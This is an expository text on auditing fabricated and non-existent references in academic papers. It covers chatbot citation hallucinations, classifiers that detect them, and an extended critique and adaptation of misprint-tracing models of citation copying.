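| A typo or other apparent human slip | 22 |
| An unusual substitute for "et al." | 14 |

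The citing authors had made no mistake in the first and third groups, which made up just over half of the total. The ACM's metadata often dropped "et al." or mangled special characters, so that "Chesñevar" became "Ches nevar". An auditor who trusted the metadata would have blamed authors for 229 errors that were not in their papers.

Most of the 225 author errors were omissions. For example, one reference to a brain-imaging study by Krueger, Huang, Liu, Santander, Weimer and Leach leaves out Huang and Liu. The coders adapted their categories from Li and colleagues, who class author-field errors as hallucinations. Denny and colleagues do not treat an omission alone as a fabrication.

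They then looked for fabrications among these 225 references and 239 others whose titles Semantic Scholar did not recognise. They counted a reference as fabricated only if repeated searches found no valid record of it and they could show that some of its information was false. Thirty of the 464 references (6.5%) met this standard, and these appeared in 14 papers.

Thirteen of the 30 references appeared to be wholly invented. The other 17 were hybrids that attached false details to a real title. One credits "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be" to three well-known researchers who did not write it, but gives the correct venue and DOI. Another gives a real paper on teacher training four wrong authors and a page range starting at 974, where no paper in those proceedings begins.

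Every hybrid had at least one false author, and ten had no correct author. This is partly because a reference whose title matched an ACM record became a candidate only if its listed authors differed from those in the record. The search would probably have missed a reference with the right title and authors but an invented venue.

All 30 fabrications were in papers from 2025 and 2026, even though the search went back to 2021. This timing is better evidence of machine origin than anything in the references themselves, because careless authors and faulty indexes existed throughout the period. The study does not mention hiding the publication year from the reviewers, so their expectations may have influenced some borderline verdicts, but that alone seems unlikely to explain why no fabrications were found in papers from 2021 to 2024.

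### Two chimeric references taken apart

İlter traced the parts of several chimeric references to the real works they came from. The table shows two of these references, which differ in accuracy.

| Field | "REPE" reference | Real paper behind it | "CodeMixBench" reference, compared with the real preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Zhang, Chen, Zhao | Zhu, Cheng, Chen, Zhuang, Huang, Zou | The real authors, Sheokand and Sawant, plus two other people |
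| Title | REPE: Representation and Prediction-Level Alignment for Multilingual Intent Detection and Slot Filling | Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners (and a long subtitle) | Altered |
| Venue | EMNLP 2024, main proceedings | ACL 2024, short papers | The ICON conference instead of arXiv |
| Identifier | A DOI of the right form for EMNLP | A different DOI | Correct |

REPE is a real method, and the subtitle of the real paper mentions representation-level and prediction-level alignment for "SLU", or spoken language understanding. The false title also mentions alignment but replaces the abbreviation with the field's two standard tasks, intent detection and slot filling. The false reference gives the correct year and names a conference that publishes similar work to the real one. Chen is the only name in both author lists, and it is too common for the match to mean much. An author writing from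 memory could paraphrase a title like this or confuse the conferences, but would be much less likely to make up a DOI with the right prefix.

The CodeMixBench reference is harder to catch because its identifier leads to a real paper on the right subject. ArXiv identifiers begin with the year and month, and this one dates from May 2025, only five months before the first version of the survey that cites it. An exact identifier that new probably came from a search or another reference list rather than from a person's or a model's memory. A chatbot could produce this mixture of correct and false details by finding the preprint online and then writing the record itself.

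An author could also produce this error by accidentally merging two records. But the same two extra co-authors appear again in the reference list, on a machine translation paper for which İlter found no record, and a single accident would not explain both entries. The other badly affected survey credits two real systems to "Smith, George; Huang, Lisa" and "Johnson, Peter; Davis, Emily", and cites both to a journal that published neither. İlter considers independent human slips a less plausible explanation for these two clusters, but does not treat the cause as established.

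Auditors vary widely in the share of fabrications they class as wholly invented, partly because a chimeric reference looks wholly invented until someone recognises its parts. A checker would probably misclassify the REPE reference in this way if they did not know the method.

### Classifying a reference by its text alone

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser tested whether software could spot hallucinated references without searching a database. For each of the benchmark's 69,557 references, the software recorded 27 features, such as the number of authors, the length of the title and whether there was a DOI. Naser then trained a classifier made up of many small decision trees to separate the references that had matched a record from those labelled hallucinated.

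The usual measure of such a classifier is the AUC, or area under the curve. If the classifier gives each reference a suspicion score *s*, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated reference scores higher than a randomly chosen real one:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s_{\mathrm{hallucinated}} > s_{\mathrm{real}})$$

Naser's classifier reached an AUC of 0.876, where random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. To see whether it would work on unfamiliar models, Naser trained it on nine models and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each of the ten. The average AUC fell to 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini.

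No single feature came close to these results; the best was the year, with an AUC of 0.619. Hallucinated references listed slightly fewer authors than real ones (1.81 on average, against 2.07) and used "et al." less often (5%, against 22%). But 78% of the real references also had no "et al.", so its absence raises the odds that a reference is hallucinated by a factor of only about 1.2.

The classifier cannot distinguish machine-made errors from human ones, because language models wrote every reference in the data, including the real ones. Its labels also depend on a match score that gave points for correct authors and year, so some of the features may reflect how the scoring worked. Many of the references labelled hallucinated were damaged references to real works.

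It would also raise far too many false alarms to serve as a detector. Its accuracy was 79.1%, while calling every reference real would have scored 58.3%. If it classified 79% of both real and non-existent references correctly, only about one flag in 100 would be right in a literature where 0.27% of references do not exist. Naser proposes using it as a first filter, treating the references it flags as likely hallucinations and checking only the rest further. Real references that it wrongly flagged would then never be searched for, although a search could show that they exist.

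Naser's results suggest that asking a chatbot for sources on the same topic is a poor way to test whether a suspicious reference came from one. When a model received the same prompt three times, 88.9% of the references that appeared in at least two answers matched a record, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared only once. Because hallucinated references tend to change from one answer to the next, failing to reproduce a reference is only weak evidence that a chatbot didn't fabricate it.

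### Who cites non-existent works, and who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues looked for patterns in the authors of affected papers and in the people whom hallucinated references name. They did this without deciding which references were hallucinated. Instead, they gave every unmatched reference from the same period the same probability *p* of being hallucinated, and a probability *q* = 1 − *p* of being an ordinary failure to match. If ordinary error accounts for 200 of 500 unmatched references, for example, *p* is 0.6 for all 500. For references that matched a record, *p* and *q* are both zero. They then estimated

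$$y_i = \alpha + \gamma_{\mathrm{category}} + \delta_t + \beta p_t + \theta q_t + \varepsilon_i$$

*y* is the trait being studied, such as the number of papers an author had already published. α is a constant, ε is the remaining error, and γ and δ account for differences between fields and periods. β is the estimated difference between hallucinated references and comparable matched ones, and θ accounts for the effect of ordinary errors.

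Papers with hallucinated references had last authors who had published much less by the end of 2022 than those on comparable papers. They had 62.1% fewer publications on arXiv, 62.6% fewer on bioRxiv, 73.2% fewer on SSRN and 27.4% fewer in PubMed Central. By 2025 their output had largely caught up. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models help inexperienced researchers write more, but that these researchers are less able to recognise a false reference. Someone writing alone also has no co-author to catch one.

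On arXiv, the authors named in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely than those in other references to match a real researcher's profile. When they matched one, the researcher had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references. Male names were also 6.4 percentage points more common. The real references in the affected papers also tended to name prominent researchers, perhaps because chatbots had suggested some of these references too.

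These patterns are of little use for judging a particular reference. The relative increase in male names is only 7.6%, so a male name barely changes the odds. An author's inexperience is no better as evidence, and treating it as suspicious would subject junior researchers to extra checks for mistakes that most of them did not make.

### How much each sign is worth

A reference with several wrong fields deserves a closer look, but a faulty database record can also produce one. *Types of Errors Hiding in Google Scholar Data* reports author errors in 53 of 273 references and title errors in 57 of 274. In some records a journal name had replaced the author, and in others the title combined parts of two chapters. Most of the researchers Xu and colleagues surveyed get their references from Google Scholar, so one click could import several errors. Style faults should not count as evidence. The references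 that Scheinfeld and Chung generated with PubMed's cite button had an average of 2.7 faults each, many of them capitalization errors in journal names.

Even a completely wrong author can have an innocent explanation. One survey in İlter's audit attributes a *Nature* feature by Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden to "Jo, A.". Paweł Jońca illustrated the feature, so the name probably came from software that misread the credits.

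Translation software can damage a reference in a similar way. If an author uses it to translate a Chinese article's title into English, the result may not match any index entry, and the authors' names may change too. The journal, volume and pages should still lead to the article, so an auditor should check them before deciding that the work does not exist. Other real works are missing from the indexes, as 19 of İlter's 326 doubtful references were.

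Recent works are especially easy to mistake for fabricated ones. Kim and colleagues asked chatbots to judge whether references were real without searching. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of the real papers in the main test, most of them from 2021 to 2023, and 75.9% of those from 2024 and 2025. A chatbot's failure to recognise a recent paper is therefore almost no evidence that it was fabricated.

The date of the *citing* paper is more useful. A paper from before ChatGPT is unlikely to contain a chatbot's invention, but a recent date does not establish that an error is machine-made. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in some computer science papers from 2025, but the rate from earlier years would account for more than half of those papers. Date is stronger evidence under the strict standard in *Testing Our Foundations*, which no reference from before 2025 met.

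A cluster of bad references in one paper suggests a common cause, but not necessarily a language model. Ordinary errors also cluster, and four papers contained 21 of the 41 real references for which İlter found faulty identifiers. A cluster could come from a careless author, a bad import, or a paper mill, which is a business that sells ready-made manuscripts and may reuse false references across them. The absence of a cluster does not rule out fabrication, since 49 of the 53 papers in Ansari's collection had only one or two fabricated citations.

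Invented co-authors who recur on different works are stronger evidence of machine error, because independent human slips are unlikely to add the same two names twice. The auditor should first rule out that they are real colleagues who often publish together, or that a corrupted reference manager entry supplied both names. Leftover placeholders such as "Firstname Lastname", which Ansari also found, are less conclusive because people use templates too.

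The citing author may also have copied the reference. One of Ansari's 100 citations had appeared in the first version of another group's preprint, and the group corrected it in later versions. Ansari suspects that a language model learned the false reference from the preprint and repeated it, but the citing author could have copied it directly. In that case, a person would have put the reference in the later paper even though a machine might have invented it.

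### What an auditor can say about one reference

After a careful search, an auditor can state that no record exists of a work with the given title and authors, and can point out details that anyone can check, such as a page on which no article begins. These findings are enough to ask the author for a copy of the work. Saying that a language model wrote the reference requires separate evidence, such as a chat log, an early draft or the author's own account. Without it, "non-existent reference" is the accurate term, because "machine-fabricated reference" would be a guess, though sometimes a good one.

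Auditors also need to publish their rule for what counts as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues found that the best-performing checker changed when they stopped counting real works with wrong details as hallucinations. They describe every flag as an accusation against a named author, and recommend sending a reference to a person for review if only one database lacks it. Even proof that a chatbot wrote a reference would not show why it was published. Ansari could not tell whether the authors had committed fraud, used the tools negligently or made an honest mistake.

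Across a whole literature, the timing of the rise in non-existent references and its link with signs of machine writing are strong evidence that language models caused much of the increase, even if nobody can prove where any one reference came from.

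## Estimating copying from repeated misprints

When several papers cite the same non-existent work, some of their authors may have copied the reference from another paper. *Misprint tracing* treats identical mistakes in different papers as evidence of such copying. In 2002 Simkin and Roychowdhury used it to estimate that only about 20% of the people who cite a paper have read it. Their data are good evidence that authors copy references, but the 20% estimate is much less secure. It describes where authors got the bibliographic details, and someone who copied those may still have read the paper.

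### From 196 misprints to 23%

Simkin and Roychowdhury studied citations of a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. The Institute for Scientific Information's citation database, now Web of Science, listed about 4,300 of them, and 196 had a misprint in the volume, page or year. They counted two misprints as identical only if every digit in those three fields matched, which gave 45 distinct misprints. The most common one appeared 78 times.

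Suppose that the first author to make each misprint had the original paper at hand, and that everyone who repeated it was copying. Then 45 authors consulted the original and 151 copied. If *D* is the number of distinct misprints and *T* the total, the share *R* of citers who consulted the original is

$$R \approx \frac{D}{T} = \frac{45}{196} \approx 0.23$$

Simkin and Roychowdhury called this an upper bound, because some of the 45 may have introduced their misprint while copying. The estimate also covers only the citations with misprints. The other 4,100 or so are correct, and a correct copy looks exactly like a reference taken from the original.

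*An introduction to the theory of citing*, a popular account by Simkin and Roychowdhury from 2006, extends the argument to correct references. The average misprint recurs 151/45, or 3.4, times after its first appearance. If authors copy correct references as often as misprinted ones, then each reference taken from the original also leads to 3.4 copies on average, including copies of copies. One reference in 4.4 therefore comes from the original, which is 23% again. This version of the argument works even if the first author to make a misprint was copying, but it requires the two copying rates to be equal.

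### The model behind the 20%

In the full model, each new citer comes across the paper in the reference list of a randomly chosen earlier citer. With probability *R* the new citer takes the details from the original, and with probability 1 − *R* copies them from that list. Either way, the citer makes a new misprint with probability *M*. After *N* citations there should be *NM* distinct misprints, so *M* is about 1% here. The total number of misprints grows at the rate

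$$\frac{dT}{dN} = M + (1-R)(1-M)\,\frac{T}{N}$$

The first term is the chance of a new misprint. The second is the chance that the citer copies, makes no new slip, and happens to copy one of the *T* references that already have a misprint. After enough citations, the misprinted share *T*/*N* settles at a constant level. Setting *M* to *D*/*N* and solving for *R* then gives

$$R = \frac{D}{T}\cdot\frac{N-T}{N-D} \approx 0.22$$

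But 4,300 citations are too few for the share to settle, because the first citations were presumably correct and copied misprints take time to accumulate. Allowing for this delay gives

$$\frac{T}{N} = \frac{M}{x}\left(1-\frac{1}{N^{x}}\right), \qquad x = R+M-RM$$

and solving it numerically lowers *R* to 17%. The published "about 20%" lies between 22% and 17%. The delay also means that the simple ratio can't fall to zero. For a paper with this many citations and this misprint rate, *D*/*T* would be about 12% even if nobody had ever consulted the original.

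The model also predicts how many misprints appear *K* times:

$$N_K \propto K^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1+\frac{1}{(1-R)(1-M)}$$

This is a form of Zipf's law, in which a few items are very common and most are rare. If *R* is 20%, γ is about 2.3, so misprints that appear 20 times should be about a fifth as numerous as those that appear ten times. In the data γ is close to 2, which fits the idea that misprints spread by copying. But this value can't be used to measure *R*, because a γ of exactly 2 would make the share of readers slightly negative. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore relied on the counts of misprints rather than this curve.

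### Twelve papers

In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* (2005), Simkin and Roychowdhury repeated the analysis for twelve famous physics papers, including the first one. For each paper, they simulated the model a million times with different values of *R* and recorded how often it produced the actual number of misprints. The table shows five of the papers.

| Cited paper | Citations | Misprints | Distinct misprints | *D*/*T* | *R* from simulation |
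|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, 1974 | 2,578 | 263 | 32 | 12% | 10% |
| Kosterlitz and Thouless, 1973 | 4,301 | 196 | 45 | 23% | 15% |
| Bak and Tang, 1989 | 397 | 61 | 18 | 30% | 19% |
| Wilson, 1969 | 1,291 | 61 | 29 | 48% | 37% |
| Feigenbaum, 1978 | 1,639 | 36 | 21 | 58% | 49% |
| All twelve | 17,879 | 914 | 248 | 27% | 18% |

The 18% in the last row is based on the assumption that *R* is the same for every paper. Under that assumption, there is a 95% probability that *R* is below 34%. Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that authors copy about 70% to 90% of citations. Three of the twelve papers fall outside that range, with simulated values of *R* above 30%. The results were compatible with a single value of 20% in a statistical test, but with so few papers the test would have detected only a large mismatch.

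The estimate applies to famous papers, the only ones with enough misprints to analyse. People who cite an obscure paper are more likely to have found it directly, since few reference lists include it. With *R* at 20%, the model implies that about four in ten citers consulted a paper that has ten citations, and that the average share for *Physical Review D* is about 33%. The often-repeated 20% is therefore too low for the literature as a whole, even if all the model's assumptions are right.

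*Theory of citing* gives the raw counts for that journal. Of 351,868 citations, 17,382 had misprints, 5,735 of them distinct, so *D*/*T* is also 33%. The agreement is partly luck, because the simple ratio tends to be too high for papers with few citations. Simkin and Roychowdhury had earlier mistakenly counted each of these distinct misprints as a separate paper.

Broadus's earlier finding that 23% of citing papers repeated an error from a well-known book need not contradict a copying rate of 70% or more, because Broadus could recognise only copies that carried the book's error. Anyone who copied the correct reference from another paper would have seemed to have consulted the original.

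### Copying a reference and reading the paper

Simkin and Roychowdhury defined a "reader" generously, as someone who had at least consulted the original paper, a well-established database or another trusted source for the bibliographic details when writing the reference. Muir (2002) put the claim more bluntly in the *New Scientist* article *Scientists exposed as sloppy reporters*, writing that most scientists do not bother to read the original.

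CITP's *Sloppy Science*, a post on a Princeton University blog, called it a fallacy to infer from a copied reference that the citer hadn't read the paper. Its author often read a paper one day and looked up the reference elsewhere another day. Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, made the same objection five years later in a mailing-list discussion, *A mathematical theory of citing* (Garfield, 2007). He described copying a reference from a review as a quick and sometimes dirty way to identify a paper one has already read.

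Simkin and Roychowdhury replied that the simplest explanation was that people who copy a reference have not read the paper. They admitted that they couldn't prove this, but continued to call copiers "non-readers". Simplicity is a weak argument, because people often read a paper and then copy its reference from elsewhere.

People can also repeat an error in something they have read closely. Mindwise's *Citing is Easy, Reading is Hard* describes a test question that Oakes published in 1986 about a comparison of two groups of 20 people. The question gives 18 degrees of freedom instead of 38. Four later publications on statistical misconceptions reproduced it almost word for word, including the mistake. The writers must have read the question, since they were using it to show how badly researchers understand statistics.

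Surveys suggest that authors often read the papers they cite superficially, which is different from not reading them at all. According to Mindwise, more than three-quarters of respondents to the survey in *Literature practices* (Klitzing, Hoekstra and Strijbos, 2019) admitted to reading some cited papers only in part. *Status drives how we cite* (Lakhani, 2020) reports on a survey of 9,380 authors about 17,154 of their citations. About 54% of the citations had little or no influence on the citing work, but authors said they read highly cited papers more closely than others. If that is true of physics, authors should have read the twelve famous papers unusually closely. However, authors may exaggerate how carefully they read, and someone who reads a famous paper closely can still copy the reference to it.

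*A mathematical theory of citing* (2007), a later paper by Simkin and Roychowdhury, supports their estimate indirectly by citing a correlation of 0.45 between how often people read papers on arXiv and how often they cite them. Squaring that gives 20%, but this is the share of the variation in citations that readings explain, so its match with the 20% of citers who supposedly read the original is a coincidence. *How Many Cited Papers are Not Read by Citing Authors?* (2003), a newsletter item from the US Office of Research Integrity, mentions a physicist who put the share of citers who read the original at 50%, but it does not explain how the physicist reached that figure.

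### Repeats without copying

A four-digit page number has 36 possible one-digit misprints, since each digit can change to nine others. If all 36 are equally likely, two authors who each get one digit wrong have a one in 36 chance of making the same mistake. The first paper, however, gave the chance of accidentally repeating such a misprint as one in 10,000 and treated coincidence as almost impossible.

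Some misprints are also much more likely than others. Christian Specht, a neurobiologist, examined citations of a 1970 *Nature* paper by Laemmli, which begins on page 680. His *Mutations of citations* found that authors tend to swap digits, mistake one digit for another of similar shape, or miss the right number by one. His *Citation mutation, revisited* (2010) compared how particular errors spread. Page 681 appeared in about 20 papers a year during the 1990s, scattered across unrelated fields, which suggests that authors kept making the mistake independently. Page 777 appeared in only a few papers, which were on closely related topics and cited one another, so copying is the best explanation for that error.

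In later work, Simkin and Roychowdhury accepted that a typical reference has only about fifty likely misprints. They replied that a misprint with a one-in-fifty chance should appear about four times among the 196 misprinted citations, not 78 times. This is a good argument that chance did not produce the most common misprint, but it does not apply to the many misprints that appeared only a few times.

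The most common misprint, which Simkin and Roychowdhury had counted 78 times, gave page 1181 as 118. In December 2002 Johannes Stegmann, of a medical library in Berlin, looked it up and could open five of the citing papers. Two had the wrong page, but the other three had cited the paper correctly, so the database had introduced the error in those three. If all 78 were database errors, removing them would raise *D*/*T* from 23% to 37%, but five papers are too few to show how many were.

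Simkin and Roychowdhury later checked 88 of the misprinted citations against the citing papers and found that 16 (18%) were correct in print. They dismissed this as tolerable noise. They also found that 39 of the repeated misprints came from papers with an author in common. Excluding those raises the ratio to 45/157, or 29%. If 18% of the remaining misprints were database errors, and all of those were repeats, the ratio would be about 35%. None of these corrections makes copying look rare, but together they could double the model's 17%.

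Garfield explained how the index could create false repeats. Its software grouped variants of a reference under one heading, and if it chose a faulty variant as the heading, every paper in the group would seem to contain the same error. Finding out which ones do requires checking the citing papers.

### The same ratio for two heavily cited papers

A later study lets us see how much these problems matter. Liang and Zhong (2023), in *Dissemination network of referencing errors*, counted errors in references to the Laemmli paper and to a 1951 paper by Lowry, the two most cited papers in the world. They focused on "double errors", where both the volume and the first page are wrong, because two authors are very unlikely to make the same one independently. They did not estimate *R*, but dividing distinct errors by total errors gives the simple ratio for each type of error.

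| Wrong field | Lowry: distinct / total | *D*/*T* | Laemmli: distinct / total | *D*/*T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First page only | 249 / 901 | 28% | 49 / 8,764 | 0.6% |
| Volume only | 30 / 112 | 27% | 285 / 7,395 | 3.9% |
| Both | 370 / 665 | 56% | 225 / 463 | 49% |
| All | 649 / 1,678 | 39% | 559 / 16,622 | 3.4% |

If the method's assumptions held, each type of error would give roughly the same estimate for the same paper. For Laemmli's paper, however, the page errors imply that under 1% of those citing it consulted the original, while the double errors imply 49%. Specht's work explains much of the gap. The database was recording about 600 citations a year with page 685, the article's last page, but most of the citing papers Specht looked at did not contain that error.

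The double errors are better evidence of copying, but they don't give a reliable count either. In eight of the ten largest groups of papers with the same double error for Lowry, at least one paper cites another in the group. Another group consists of 13 papers from 1999 to 2007 that share an author and all give volume 261 and page 6300. The simple ratio would count them as one reader and twelve copiers. More probably, one person kept reusing an old entry, and the error doesn't show whether that person had read Lowry's paper.

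### If authors copy correct references at a different rate

The model is hardly affected if careless authors are over-represented among misprints, as a commenter argued in *Scientists Don't Read the Papers They Cite*, a 2002 discussion on the website Slashdot. The same is true if people who read what they cite take more care with the details. This is because *D*/*T* depends on how often people repeat existing misprints, not on who made them first. For the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper, the long-run estimate would be 22% if only copiers made new misprints and 23% if only people who consulted the original made them.

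A difference in copying rates matters much more. Let *c* be the rate at which authors copy misprinted references relative to correct ones. Ignoring small terms, the estimate becomes

$$R \approx 1-\frac{1-D/T}{c}$$

Simkin and Roychowdhury assume that *c* is 1. If authors copy misprinted references 10% less often, perhaps because they notice and correct some of them, *R* falls from 23% to 14%. If they copy them 10% more often, perhaps because a misprint appeared in a popular review, *R* rises to 30%. *c* can't be estimated from the misprints alone, so the uncertainty is greater than the simulations indicate.

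### Reference managers and DOIs

Authors and publishers now leave fewer misprints to trace. Specht found that the 681 slip fell from about 20 cases a year in the 1990s to fewer than 10 a year in the following decade, and suggested that reference managers were responsible. Publishers also began to match references against Crossref, and when they correct a copied misprint they remove the evidence of copying. Krichel's mailing-list post *accuracy of Thomson data* (2007) forwards a message from Mark Doyle of the American Physical Society, who put the error rate in references from 1893 to 1995 at about 10%. He said that with Crossref checks, the rate in the society's own journals had fallen to well under 1%.

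Shared faulty records make the remaining errors harder to interpret. For the 16 papers that cite AugMix under the same wrong title, the simple ratio would be 1/16, which would mean that 94% of their authors had copied from another paper, but perhaps all of them used the same cite button. The 2002 definition counts an author who used a well-established database as a reader, yet the misprint method would class that author as a copier if the database record were wrong.

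Identical wording can reveal copying even when the reference is correct. *Citation sentence reuse behavior of scientists* (2017) identified about 26,000 computer science papers in which the text around a citation was identical to that in another paper. Some authors may have reused their own sentences, so this method also requires checking whether the papers share an author.

### What misprint tracing assumes

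The table lists the assumptions needed to estimate from repeated misprints the share of citers who consulted the original, and how the estimate changes if an assumption is false.

| Assumption | Effect on the estimated share if it is false |
|---|---|
| Identical errors rarely arise twice by chance | Too low |
| The errors are in the citing papers, not just in the index | Too low if the index repeats its own errors |
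| Papers with the same error do not share an author | Too low |
| Authors who repeat an error copied it from another paper, not from a shared database record | Too low |
| Authors copy misprinted and correct references at the same rate | Too high if they copy misprinted ones less often, too low if more often |
| The cited paper has enough citations for the misprinted share to settle | Too high if the auditor uses the simple ratio |

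Calling the result a share of *readers* requires the further assumption that people who copy a reference have not read the work.

The first assumption matters most, because without it a repeated misprint is not evidence of copying. It is also easy to overestimate how safe this assumption is, because the number of possible coincidences grows quickly with the number of misprints made. If a reference could be misprinted in 50 equally likely ways, 45 authors who each made one misprint independently would produce only about 30 different misprints, and the other 15 would look like copies.

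An auditor should therefore give little weight to a page number that is wrong by one digit, and much more to an error that few people would make independently. In an example from Mindwise, a 2012 editorial cited Rosenthal's "The file drawer problem and tolerance for null results" as "An introduction to the file drawer problem", and 21 other papers repeated that title exactly. A typing slip would not produce that title, but a language model could give many users the same wrong one.

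## Tracing how a non-existent reference spreads

Misprint tracing is used to estimate how many authors consulted the original work, but nobody can consult a work that does not exist. Anyone who cites one must have taken the reference from another paper, a shared source such as a database or template, or a language model, unless they made it up themselves. Repeated details can still help an auditor work out which of these a reference came from, but identical references are not necessarily copies of each other.

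### A sample reference cited as if it were real

Non-existent references were spreading before language models existed. Pieter Kroonenberg, a Dutch statistician, tried to find "The art of writing a scientific article", supposedly by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton in the *Journal of Science Communications*. Anne-Wil Harzing recounts in *The mystery of the phantom reference* (2017) that neither the article nor the journal existed. The publisher Elsevier had invented the reference to show authors how to format their lists. Nearly 400 papers in Web of Science cited it. Most were conference papers, many of them in Elsevier's Procedia series, whose authors write in a template that includes the invented reference.

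Some of these authors probably forgot to delete the sample reference from the template. If all 400 references were identical, the simple ratio from misprint tracing (distinct errors divided by total errors) would be 1/400, and an auditor would conclude that 399 authors had copied from other papers. More likely, most of them got the reference directly from the template. The citing papers share a publisher and a template file, but they need not share a subject or cite one another. An auditor can also check whether any sentence in the paper cites the reference, since a leftover sample may appear only in the reference list.

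### The wrong AugMix title

The wrong AugMix title is a reference error, but we can ask the same question about it: where did the repeated detail come from? The 16 conference papers that use it are a small part of the 220 citations Google Scholar counts under that title. Xu and colleagues suggest that researchers may be copying such errors from one another, but many could have got this one from OpenReview's cite button. The title may be an early one that the paper's authors later changed.

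Authors who copied the reference from another paper would tend to cite that paper too, unlike authors who used the button. If OpenReview corrected its record, the button would stop producing the error, but authors would continue to copy it from older papers.

Xu and colleagues followed one faulty reference from a paper at a leading conference into later papers that copied it. They also list ten invalid titles that recur in their collection and together account for 48 of the 739 invalid references. After AugMix, the next two most common titles appear in seven and five papers, and the other seven in two or three each. Several of the ten clearly refer to real papers. One differs by a single letter from the title of a well-known 1993 paper by Hinton and van Camp on keeping neural networks simple. An audit therefore has to separate damaged references from non-existent ones before using repeated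 errors to trace how inventions spread.

### "Education governance and datafication"

In December 2025 Ben Williamson, an education researcher who edits a journal, found a submission that cited an article Williamson had never written. A web search turned up the same title with a different co-author, year and journal. Williamson described the discovery in a blog post, *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, which Pam (2026) reproduces in part.

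| Field | Version in the submission | Version found online |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | B. Williamson | B. Williamson and N. Piattoeva |
| Title | Education governance and datafication | Education Governance and Datafication |
| Year | 2021 | 2022 |
| Journal | European Educational Research Journal | Education and Information Technologies |
| Volume and pages | 20(3), 279–296 | 27, 3515–3531 |

Both versions are chimeric references. Williamson works on all three topics in the title, has published in the first journal, and has written with Nelli Piattoeva, though not for the second journal. A language model, or anyone who knows the field, could guess most of these details. The page ranges are much harder to guess, so two papers that cite the reference with the same page range are more likely to have a common source than two that share only the title.

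By late 2025 the reference had a Google Scholar entry with 43 citations, according to Tay. Google Scholar may have grouped several versions of the reference under that entry, so the 43 papers did not necessarily all print the same one. Tay suspects that some people found the entry and cited it, others copied the reference from earlier papers, some chatbots found web pages citing it, and others invented similar references that Google Scholar then matched to the entry.

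Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Tay takes this as a sign that people may have created the reference, perhaps by confusing two real papers, but notes that the sources are poor and the dates may be wrong. Comparing each paper's date with the year in its version of the reference can reveal such errors. If a paper dated 2019 cites an article dated 2022, at least one date is wrong, or someone changed the reference list later.

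In *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, Spennemann (2026) collected 137 accessible papers through Google Scholar and Google and compared their versions of the reference. Nearly 30% of the cases were duplicates, so most versions were different recombinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. If everyone had copied the Google Scholar entry, the references would have been far more alike.

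With so few duplicates, the simple ratio would be at least 70%. In misprint tracing, that would mean at least 70% of citing authors had consulted the original, which is impossible here because the work does not exist. The ratio can at most estimate what share of the references someone or something composed afresh instead of copying.

Spennemann also had AI write ten essays on datafication and school governance. Most of the references were real or partly accurate, but 9.2% were hallucinated, and one exactly matched the most common version of the Williamson reference. So a model can supply the full reference to a user who has never seen a paper that cites it. The experiment does not show how the model got the reference. Unless web search was off, the model could have found it online, and a model trained recently enough could have learned it from the citing papers. Ten essays are also too few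 to estimate precisely how often this happens. If one essay in ten contained the exact reference, the true rate could be from under 1% to about 45%.

For the study, Spennemann asked ChatGPT 5-mini how it produces citations. According to the response, it reconstructs plausible references from learned patterns when there is no verification. This matches experimental findings, but a chatbot's description of its own workings is not independent evidence, because the explanation could come from its training text.

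### Why identical references need not be copies

Misprint tracing works best if two people are unlikely to make the same mistake separately. If *q* with the subscript *s* is the probability that a new reference takes the form *s*, then two independent references are identical with probability

$$P(\text{identical}) = \sum_s q_s^2$$

If 50 misprints are equally likely, the chance that two independent errors match is 1/50, or 2%. If a language model produces one version of a reference half the time, the chance that two independent outputs match is at least 25%, however many other versions are possible. The chance of a match therefore depends more on how often the model produces its most common versions than on how many versions it could produce.

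In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) measured how often models reuse the same names for fictional experts. They tested nine versions of Anthropic's Claude, ten of OpenAI's GPT and one of Google's Gemini, using 30 prompts of each kind. When asked for one expert, Claude Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez in 66% of its answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in up to 93%. At Claude Sonnet 4's rate, two people asking separately would both get Elena Vasquez about 44% of the time.

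They also found that certain names appear together at rates they describe as far above chance. When they asked for a pair of experts, Claude Opus 4 named both Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen in 20% of its answers, twice the 10% expected if it had chosen the names independently at their usual rates. The difference was smaller for Sonnet 4, at 23% against an expected 18%. With 30 prompts, these gaps amount to only two or three answers, so the evidence for pairing within any one version is modest. Even so, an auditor should not estimate the chance of a coincidence by multiplying the probabilities of separate details, because a model that produces one may be more likely to produce the other.

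These prompts asked for fictional people, and references seem to repeat less. Xu and colleagues repeated requests and scored how stable each model's references were. The averages reached 0.58 for real references but only 0.23 for hallucinated ones.

A low rate can still produce many identical references, because so many people use the same few chatbots. Suppose a model gives a particular version of a non-existent reference in one answer out of 1,000, and 20,000 authors ask it about the topic. About 20 of them will receive that version independently. If they all publish it, an auditor using the old method would count 19 of the 20 references as copies.

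### An adapted tracing procedure

An auditor tracing a non-existent reference has to estimate how common coincidences are, and can do so by asking a model the same question many times.

1. Search for the title, for each named author with words from the title, and for the journal with the page range. Open every citing paper and record each field as printed, because an index may have merged different versions.
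2. Count papers by the same author once. Set aside references that a template or a faulty database record could have supplied.
3. Put the papers in order, using dates that their authors could not choose, such as the date on which an agency registered the DOI.
4. Ask language models for references on the topics of the citing papers, many times and with web search switched off. Use the versions that were available when the earliest papers appeared. Record how often the title comes up and which details accompany it.
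5. Compare each version's share of the papers with its share of the models' answers.
6. If a version is much more common in the papers than in the answers, check whether the papers that contain it cite one another or have the same wording around the citation.

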